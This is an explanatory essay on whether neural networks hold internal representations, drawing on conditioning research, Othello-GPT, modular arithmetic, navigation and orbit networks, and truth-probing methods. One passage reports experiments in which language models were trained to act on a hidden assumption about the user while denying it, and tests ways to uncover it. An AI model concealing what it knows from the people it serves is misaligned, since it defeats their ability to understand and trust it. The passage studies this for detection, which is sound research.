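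Suppose a monkey has learned that juice follows a light, with V(light) = 1 and γ = 1. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the prediction error δ is 1. When the juice arrives as predicted, δ is 0, and if it fails to arrive, δ is −1. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys' brains follow this pattern. The cells fire more at the unexpected light, do not react to the expected juice, and briefly stop firing when the juice fails to come. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment in rats, but artificially activated dopamine cells when the expected sugar arrived. The rats then learned more about the added stimulus, as they should if the cells signal prediction error. Neuroscientists still argue about whether dopamine signals anything else.

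So a theory of conditioning became one of the most successful theories in neuroscience, but only after it had changed. V is a single number, like Hull's habit strength, but it is also a simple representation, because it stands for expected reward and the animal uses it for that reason. Tolman would have recognized its limits. A rat that had stored only the value of pressing a lever would keep pressing after the food had become unpleasant. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan therefore proposed that the brain uses both stored values and a model of what each action leads to.

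### Two arguments for studying behavior

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that some interpretability researchers rely too little on behavior. It discusses attempts to find out whether language models have beliefs. A researcher looks for an internal state that tracks whether statements are true, is consistent with the model's other such states, works across subjects and influences the output. The researcher concludes that a state meeting all four conditions is a belief.

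Friedman and Duede object that acceptance, which differs from belief, can meet much the same conditions. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and plan the defense accordingly, without believing it. Philosophers say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while what people accept depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on sentences labeled "true" and "false" cannot tell belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede have a similar worry about the rhyming model. A second candidate rhyme that still influences the line might show that the model had not committed to the first, or it might be a backup plan of the kind people often keep.

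They also borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish change their own electrical signals when another fish comes near. Researchers had studied this response using signals that covered the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that prey produces much smaller, local signals. When they applied signals like these, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

This is a convincing argument that researchers need to study a model in many settings before saying what its internal states are. It does not show that outputs are enough, because a researcher could raise the stakes and read the probe at the same time. Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability is useful, and Konigsberg accepts that behavior is indispensable, so they disagree less than their titles suggest.

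Others want to return to behaviorism. Bugallo argued in a 2026 article that cognitivism prevents us from understanding AI. A radical behaviorist account, in Skinner's sense, treats a language model's output as overt behavior and the activity of its inner layers as covert behavior. The prompt is a combination of stimuli, and each word the model produces becomes part of the stimulus for the next. Training strengthens whatever reduces the error. The model can respond sensibly to a new prompt because it recombines many small associations. With enough capacity, it also picks up abstract rules, since these reduce the error more efficiently than surface patterns do. Many different internal structures could have produced the same behavior, so this account explains the behavior by the training history rather than the structure.

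Much of this is a reasonable description of training. But a state that embodies an abstract rule is a representation whatever we call it, like the silent "odd" or "even" of the counting device. The claim that structure hardly matters is also too strong. In 2020 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained the same language model 100 times on the same examples, changing only the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. The 100 copies were about equally accurate on new examples of the same kind. But when tested on whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor," which it does not, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

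A behaviorist can answer that the order of the training data and the starting weights are also part of a network's history, as with the two rats that learned different maps, but researchers can check this in networks.

### A complete training history

Simon and colleagues write that a network's design, data, training objective, and learning rule with its starting weights determine the trained network, and that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." An engineer who saves all of these, including the random numbers, can repeat the training with just one of them changed. Researchers can therefore test which part of a network's history explains its behavior, while Skinner could only assume that an animal's history did.

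In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied how language models learn an unusual English construction, "a beautiful five days." They trained small models on about 100 million words, then trained new ones on the same text with every example of the construction removed. The new models still preferred it to ungrammatical versions such as "a five beautiful days." When the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days," the models learned the construction less well. This explains how the models generalized to a new construction by referring to their training history, without describing any internal state. Chomsky had complained that behaviorists could not say which familiar sentences a new one resembles, and this experiment provided part of the answer.

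The advantage is smaller for the largest models. Retraining one to test a single change would cost far too much, and companies seldom publish their training data. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 but not the text it learned from. Outside researchers can therefore read the model's activations but have to guess at its training history, whereas Skinner knew the history of a rat he had raised and trained himself but could not read its neural activity.

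## Have internal representations explained network behavior that input-output study missed?

Psychologists could judge the cognitive map by whether it led to findings that records of turns and rewards did not. Researchers can judge claims about what a neural network's activations stand for in the same way. Such a claim may predict something that the network's training and outputs had not revealed. But it may only redescribe behavior researchers already knew about, or lead them to expect abilities the network does not have.

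### A board inside a list of moves

One of the best-studied examples is a network that learned the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A move can recolor discs placed much earlier, so a disc's color may no longer show who placed it.

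Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as C5 and E3, and never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

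To check whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it could not have seen was still only 0.02 percent. This rules out memorization as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the network keeps track of the board.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer. A probe with an extra layer of units misclassified as few as 1.7 percent, but the same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26 percent when it read an untrained network.

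If the network uses this internal board, changing a disc on it should change the predicted moves. The researchers calculated how to edit the activations to change the probe's output, for example from a white disc to a black one. They applied the edit at several successive layers because the network partly restored the original disc after a single edit. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edits to 0.12 with them.

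The same experiment on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most impressive result, because the network could not have found the legal moves for an impossible board in a list of past games. The board hypothesis made a definite prediction here that could have failed, whereas an input-output theory makes none.

### "Mine" and "yours"

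A probe with its own layer of units can do some computing itself, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe may have worked out the state of the board when the network had not. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) addressed this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by training linear probes on a different question, whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

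| What the probe reports | Type of probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | With an extra layer | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The difference is easy to explain. Write black as +1 and white as −1, both for the color of a disc and for the player about to move, and write "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1. Then

color = owner × player to move

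For example, if a disc is "yours" and white is about to move, its color is (−1) × (−1) = +1, or black. A linear probe can add these two values but not multiply them, so it can read a disc's owner from the activations but not its color.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board more simply, by adding the direction for "mine," "yours" or "empty" to the activations. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. They count this as a success for the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent properties as directions in their activations.

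Later work supports the basic finding. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" against a harder baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed color. The probe reached 99 percent accuracy and closed 92 percent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. The activations must therefore contain the results of the color changes, the hard part of tracking the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they had learned similar board features.

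The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT in 2023 to support the claim that language models build models of the world, and connected this to understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network represents the board and uses it to predict moves, but argues that calling this representation a "world model" does not show that the network has any further kind of understanding.

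The board hypothesis also predicts how the network behaves when its activations are left unchanged. If two games reach the same board by different moves, the network should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using Othello-GPT and a second network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. They sampled continuations that were plausible under the network's predictions after one game and checked whether the network gave each move at least a 1 percent probability after the other.

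The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, while the championship network scored 0.00. This test is strict, because a single disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. But the championship network also failed an easier test. When the researchers replaced about one move in ten with another legal move, it finished only 5 percent of games without making an illegal move, compared with 97 percent for the network trained on random games.

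The board hypothesis predicted new behavior correctly for one network but incorrectly for the other, the championship network. The best probe could read about 91 percent of squares from the championship network's activations, but that accuracy would have been a poor reason to trust the network with an unusual game.

### One board, many small rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account of Othello-GPT, in which the network updates its internal board and then uses the board to find the legal moves. Researchers who looked for the procedure behind each step found something messier than the rules of Othello.

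*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One is roughly that if someone has played at A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and other rules then correct the mistake in later layers. The researchers also found 610 units that become active almost exactly when one of a few patterns makes a particular move legal.

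A reader of the article objected that this may be what an algorithm looks like when a computer runs many of its steps at once. Even a short program for finding legal moves makes a long series of local checks. The network also has only eight layers, while a game can have up to 60 moves, each of which may depend on the color changes before it. A collection of local rules may therefore be close to the best solution available to such a network.

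Nanda and colleagues found a clearer problem for the two-step account. If the network needed the whole board to find the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. In the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared first. Editing the network's representation of the board near the end of a game still changed its predictions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses both the board and some shortcuts. The claim that the network represents the board was right, but it did not explain how the network computes the board or whether the network always needs it.

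A chess network that plays strong moves may have learned to look ahead, or it may only recognize good positions, and strong play alone cannot show which. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents its own best moves in later turns, and that in some positions its choice of the next move depends on these representations.

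### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can also give the same answers by different methods. The best example is *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Eight hours after 7 o'clock, it is 3 o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 when there are 12 numbers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Lawrence Chan and others worked out how a small network adds with 113 numbers. With 12 numbers, its method would solve 7 + 8 like this:

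1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. The angles are α = 210° and β = 240°. The network represents them by their cosines and sines, which are (−0.87, −0.50) and (−0.50, −0.87).
2. Combine these with the formulas cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β. The results are 0 and 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°.
3. Give each possible answer the score cos(α + β − γ), where γ is the angle of that answer. The number 3, at 90°, scores 1. Its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

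With 113 numbers, the neighbors of the right answer score about 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1 to separate them reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from several clocks that turn at different speeds. The right answer scores high on all of them, while a wrong answer scores high on only some.

This finding also explained an odd delay in the network's training. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the possible sums. It soon got all of these right, but it did poorly on the other sums for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. Someone who looked only at the answers might have concluded that nothing useful happened during those steps.

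But the researchers could remove the clock method's contribution from the network's scores and measure how much worse it did on the training sums. The damage grew steadily from about step 1,400 to step 9,400, before most of the improvement on new sums. The network had been building the general method while it still relied partly on memorized answers, which the researchers could not have seen from accuracy alone. However, they needed the finished network to know which clocks to look for, so they could not have used this measure to predict the improvement.

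Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then reported a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The "pizza" method averages the two points on the clock face instead of adding their angles. For 7 + 8, which is 3 on a clock, the average lies at 225°. For any other pair that adds up to 3, the average lies on the same line through the center, at either 225° or 45°. A network can therefore find the answer from the line, much like identifying which slice of a pizza contains the point.

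The drawback is that the average moves closer to the center as the two numbers move apart. In the simplest version, this multiplies every score by |cos((α − β)/2)|:

| Sum | Clock's score for 3 | Pizza's score for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 + 9 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 + 10 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Both methods choose 3 each time, so a researcher can't tell them apart by their answers but can by their scores, which show how strongly the network prefers its answer. Anderson proved that some rival model will match any given behavior, but these two rivals match only if the researcher ignores the scores. The internal descriptions predicted where this difference would appear.

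Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design could switch it between the clock and pizza methods, and that some networks used several methods side by side. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use the same method depends partly on how detailed the description of the method is.

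### Directions without a map

In the taxi experiment by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, internal evidence was misleading. They generated routes between the starting points and destinations of real taxi rides in Manhattan and trained networks to predict each turn. One set of routes used the shortest paths. For a second set, they varied the street lengths to imitate traffic before finding the shortest paths. A third set consisted of random walks through the streets.

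Between 96 and 99 percent of the networks' routes were valid on trips whose combination of start and destination was new, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time. A linear probe could also identify the current intersection, out of more than 4,500, from the activations at least 91 percent of the time. These results alone would suggest that the networks had learned a map.

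The researchers then forced the networks to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another real street, always leaving a route to the destination. The table gives the percentage of trips that the networks completed with only valid turns.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
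| Shortest paths with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

This is the computer version of closing the usual alley in a rat's maze, and the first two networks did about as badly as the rats that failed to find a short cut. The networks' failure is harder to explain by a lack of information. A rat in a high-walled alley may lose its sense of direction, but the networks' input included the start, the destination and every turn so far, which is enough to work out the current position given a street map.

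The researchers also gave the networks the same continuation test as in Othello, using different routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The networks trained on shortest paths and on shortest paths with traffic scored 0.10 and 0.05 out of 1, and even the one trained on random walks scored only 0.50. To draw a map that fitted that network's routes, the researchers had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others.

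The network trained on random walks shows that fairly robust behavior does not require a fully coherent map. It also suggests that the others failed because they had seen only efficient trips, which gave them little experience of recovering from a wrong turn. Pigeons trained on a single pair of circles similarly had little reason to learn a relation, and more varied training helped in both cases.

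The detour test that exposed this problem was behavioral, so Watson could have run it. But the usual behavioral measure, whether a system's next moves are legal, had missed the problem. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate the weakness of that measure with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because the columns are rarely full. Legal next moves are therefore weak evidence that a system tracks the board.

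Researchers designed better tests by asking what a network with a real map would do, so the map hypothesis was useful, as it was in the mazes, even though it turned out to be mostly false. The probe was misleading because, as with the grammar probes, an observer can sometimes read information that the network doesn't use, and that information may be lost when the network has to take a detour.

### Orbits without gravity

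Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied similar reasoning to physics. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. Newton explained such orbits by a force between the planet and the sun,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

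where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned something like this law, a little further training should be enough for it to predict the force.

The researchers gave the network some correct forces and trained it to predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers on the network's predictions for five different samples of solar systems. The program found five different nonsensical formulas, including one that made the force depend on a single mass and ignored distance. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

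They also tested whether networks trained on Othello could use the board for a new purpose. They labeled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained the network on a few examples and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70, and one with no experience of Othello scored 0.71. Spence and Lippitt's rats did better because they could put what they already knew to a new use.

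The orbit result is less conclusive about whether the network had learned any coherent law. Kepler accurately described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, so a network could predict positions well without representing force. A failure to learn forces quickly is evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in particular.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the orbit network to find out why it had failed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network began with no information about which intervals were adjacent. After training, the best linear probe recovered only about 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates. When Liu and colleagues plotted what the network had learned about a circular orbit, they got four blurred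 clouds instead of a circle. A network that represents positions this badly can hardly calculate the distance that Newton's law requires.

This explanation led to a successful prediction. Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors to the training data so the networks would learn to tolerate errors in their own predictions. These networks learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also restricted the input for each prediction to the most recent positions, the networks developed representations of force. Newton's law requires only a planet's current position and velocity, while a longer record helps in fitting an ellipse.

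The researchers knew which law they wanted, so the experiment does not show that networks will discover unknown laws. But it does show how the two kinds of study can work together. The researchers could tell from the network's behavior that something was wrong, and they got an idea of what was wrong and how to change it from the internal representation.

### Finding what a network conceals

In these experiments, the researchers already knew the rules of the game, the streets or the law of gravity. Internal evidence would be most valuable when nobody knows the answer and a model's outputs may hide it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained language models to act on information while denying that they had it. One model answered questions as though the user were a woman but would not reveal this assumption when asked.

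The researchers then compared ways of helping another language model guess the secret. Methods that read activations helped, but in most tests the best method was to write the first few words of the secret-keeping model's answer and let it continue, which requires no access to activations. This suggests that behavioral study can sometimes uncover a fact that a model conceals. However, the secrets were simple and the researchers had planted them, so a model that had learned to deceive during ordinary training might be harder to catch.

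Some popular tools for reading activations have also done worse than simpler ones. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped the features would match concepts people recognize. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that an ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even kinds it had not been trained on, while classifiers that used the dictionary features did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the two methods that year after comparing them on more than 100 datasets.

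A recent result from Othello is slightly more favorable. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to detect illegal moves from how far Othello-GPT's activations shifted between one move and the next, without training the detector on labeled examples. Given one legal and one illegal move, the detector identified the illegal one about 68 percent of the time. With the best of eight sparse autoencoders, this rose to about 75 percent, though choosing the best one after seeing the results probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. Also, anyone who knows the rules of Othello can identify an illegal move without looking inside the network.

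In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioral safety methods are not reliable against sophisticated failures such as deception, but that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with them either. The linear probe that outperformed the dictionary in the DeepMind result also uses activations, so the result does not support going back to studying outputs alone. The probe made a useful prediction by detecting harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds. The dictionary described the same activations in more detail, but the extra detail did not help with this task.

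## When should a representation found in a network count as real?

Psychologists of the 1950s could not have run any of these experiments on a rat, because they could watch it turn left but couldn't read or replace its memory of the food. Researchers who study a neural network can read every activation, copy it into another run or change it to any number, and repeat the run on the same input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move every atom at will. But they add that researchers who know every part of a network may still not understand it. The quantities that matter in its computation usually don't correspond to single units, so researchers have to guess at them, much as physicists had to guess at particles.

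Suppose researchers claim that a direction in a language model's activations encodes whether a statement is true. To find a statement's position along this direction, they calculate a weighted sum,

t = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the a's are activations and the w's are weights that the researchers chose. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, t is an intervening variable, and nobody can doubt that it exists. The claim that the model uses t to represent truth is a hypothetical construct, and it may be false even if the researchers know every activation exactly.

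### Reading truth from activations

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) keeps the first two conditions but drops the one about misrepresentation.

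Both measure information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If half the statements in a set are true, the uncertainty about whether a statement is true is 1 bit. Suppose a probe that reads the activations correctly classifies 90 percent of the true statements and 90 percent of the false ones. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain once the probe's answer is known, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about whether a statement is true.

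As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues, a state can carry a lot of information without being a representation. The wear on the rat's paws was a simple example. A language model's activations usually carry enough information to identify the sentence it has just read. A powerful probe could therefore identify the sentence "Paris is in France" from the activations and classify it as true using facts the probe learned during its own training.

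Davies and Khakzar describe an extreme case of probing. Engineers sometimes freeze the weights of a trained image network and train a language model to write captions from its activations. The language model is formally a probe of the image network, but nobody would conclude that the image network can write English.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* to detect probes that learn a task themselves instead of reading the answer from the network's representations. For the truth probe, a researcher could toss a coin for each city and use the result to label every statement about that city "true" or "false". The model cannot represent the results of the coin tosses, so a probe that predicts them for new statements about the same cities must have memorized each city's label.

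Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and, for comparison, a random label assigned to that word. A linear probe got about 97 percent of the parts of speech right, but only about 71 percent of the random labels. A probe with an extra layer of units got about 97 percent of the parts of speech and 93 percent of the random labels. The larger probe's success on parts of speech is weaker evidence about the model, because that probe could learn nearly any labels.

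Researchers who use only simple probes, such as linear ones, may miss information that the later layers of a network use. Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but the adult may also be able to follow clues that the child cannot.

### Statements with "not" in them

Even a simple probe can detect the wrong property. Yetman describes an experiment in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on a 30-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama, using six sets of true and false statements. The probes classified between 72 and 97 percent of the statements correctly. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, and some probes did worse than chance. They concluded that the probes had probably detected something that merely correlated with truth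 in the original sets.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation. They found that true and false statements differ along two directions, and that one of these reverses when a statement contains a negation. In simplified form,

activations = τ·g + τ·p·d

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one, and g and d are the two directions. In ordinary statements p is always +1, so a probe trained only on these cannot separate g from d and uses both. If g and d are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2 (invented values), the probe gives these scores:

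| Statement | Correct label | Probe trained on ordinary statements | Probe that uses only g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | false | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | true | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on ordinary statements gets every negated one wrong. A probe trained on both kinds can learn to ignore d.

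Yetman replies that a state can still carry information about truth through something correlated with it. Cells in the visual cortex respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses them to find out about objects. The defense is reasonable, but it means researchers have to know how the network uses a state before they can say what the state represents.

### Changing the model's verdict

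In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether a language model uses its representation of truth. They gave the model several statements labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE," followed by a new one for it to label. When they moved the activations for the new statement along a truth direction, the model became more likely to label a false statement "TRUE," and moving them the other way had the opposite effect. This is much better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that later layers respond to the change.

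The result of an intervention can still be hard to interpret. If the model's answer stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at once, either of which would have been enough. With a network, researchers can rerun the same input with either copy removed, or both. If the answer does change, the edit may have altered something besides truth. Harding therefore suggests checking that probes for other properties still give the same results after the edit.

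In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a less obvious problem. Imagine a layer with two units, P and Q. P is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. Q is always 0 on ordinary text, but a later layer reads it and makes the model answer "false" whenever Q is negative. On ordinary text, P + Q equals P, so a probe can read truth from the sum perfectly.

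A researcher then takes a true statement, with P = 1 and Q = 0, and lowers both units by 1, so that their sum is −1, as it would be for a false statement. P is now 0 and Q is −1, and the model answers "false." The direction P + Q passes both the probe test and the intervention test, although the model never uses P, the only unit that tracks truth. Editing the units separately would reveal the problem here, but in a large network researchers may not know which parts to separate.

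### Could the state be wrong?

Use also matters for deciding when a state is mistaken. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever can be learned from the causal history of a thing, so information is always true, whereas a representation may be false. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms that shift everything to the left, who therefore reaches to the left of an object. Because the shift is regular, the person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. We still want to say that those states represent the object in the wrong place, but a measure of information gives no basis for saying so. Likewise, a probe that is wrong 90 percent of the time provides as much information about truth as one that is right 90 percent of the time.

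Suppose the model reads "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the truth direction gives it a high score. The model has made a mistake if the direction represents truth, but the score may be accurate if the direction represents what people commonly say. These two properties agree for most statements, so a probe's accuracy on ordinary statements is weak evidence for one over the other.

On Shea's account, we should ask which property helps explain the network's success at its training task. But a language model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so its training doesn't clearly favor truth over common belief. Researchers should test the model on popular misconceptions before they call a direction a representation of truth.

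Yetman drops Harding's misrepresentation criterion because accuracy does not by itself explain success. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will get lost if they hold it the wrong way round, and a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well if they stay on them. These are good examples against tying accuracy closely to success. But Harding requires only that a representation can be wrong, and we can call the second map wrong about the side streets only because it represents them.

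### Many explanations of one small network

A direction might pass all of these tests, but competing explanations might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations using networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate. The networks learned simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, which is the odd-or-even task with only two symbols.

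An even smaller network, built by hand, shows how the problem arises. Unit A adds the two inputs. Unit B adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is A − 2B.

| Inputs | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We could say that A represents "at least one 1," that B represents "two 1s," and that the network computes "at least one but not two." Or we could say that the network adds in binary, where A is the total, B is the carried 1, and the output is the digit to write down. The two accounts differ on whether A represents the number of 1s or only whether there are any. Changing A from 2 to 1 in the last row might help decide between them, but the output would be −1, and researchers would first have to agree on what −1 means.

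Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of a network that give the right answers on their own, and then for logical operations that each part could be performing. One small network contained dozens of such circuits, and each had hundreds of possible interpretations on average. The researchers also started from candidate algorithms and used interventions to look for parts of the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps. Several algorithms matched perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several places in the network.

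### A map that fits everything

Anderson showed that researchers cannot distinguish a model from a recoded copy of it by behavior alone. Access to a network's activations rules out many rival models, because a model's steps must also match what happens inside the network. But to check this, researchers need a way to translate between the activations and the model's steps.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) examines how researchers translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. In one of its tasks, a network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to," where the right answer is "Mary." An algorithm for this task might have a variable for the position of the right name. To check whether the network uses such a variable, researchers run it on two sentences and translate the activations from each run into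 the algorithm's variables. They then copy the variable's value from one run to the other, translate the result back into activations and let the network finish. If its answers change as the algorithm predicts, the network matches the algorithm.

Most researchers allow only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that without limits on the translation, any algorithm can be matched to any network. They then trained flexible translations for language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, but the match with the algorithm reached 100 percent. In principle, a flexible translation can identify the sentence from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do and choose new activations that make the later layers give that answer. The translation then performs the computation attributed to the network, as the overpowered probe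 did, except that the match now survives interventions.

This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for good explanations, *explanatory faithfulness*. Like Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, it requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, but whether the steps match depends on which translations are allowed.

Thomas Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem with sparse autoencoders in 2025. They replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. Another language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted when the feature would be active. In many settings, the scores were about as high for the random networks as for trained ones.

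A random network still gives similar activations to repeated words, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a word even if the network has learned nothing. A sensible description of a feature is therefore poor evidence that training produced the feature or that the network uses it, though this doesn't show that a trained network's features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend always comparing trained networks with random ones and measuring how abstract the features are.

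The features also vary from one autoencoder to another. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same activations from a Llama 3 model, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only about 30 percent of their features. If the features already existed in the network and the autoencoders just found them, we would expect more agreement.

### What could narrow the choice?

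One remedy is to allow only linear translations, because each unit in a network computes a weighted sum and can therefore read a direction in one step. This assumes that networks encode what matters as directions, and some may not. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small networks trained to repeat a sequence stored the position of each item in the size of the activations rather than in their direction.

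Another option is to penalize complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) did this for probes by counting the bits needed to send someone the correct labels, given the activations. Random labels took many more bits than real ones, even when a probe could eventually learn both. This approach assumes that complexity can be measured fairly and that the network's own method is simple. Othello-GPT's many local rules suggest that a network's method may not be simple.

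Researchers can also require an explanation to predict what happens on new inputs. A translation that has memorized its training sentences will fail on others. This test is limited, because the truth probes could do well on new statements of the familiar kind and still fail on statements containing "not". As in the animal experiments, researchers have to think of rival explanations and then choose new inputs for which those explanations predict different results. It also helps to run the whole procedure on an untrained network, because success there shows that the method can find structure that training did not produce.

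### Words the model is ready to say

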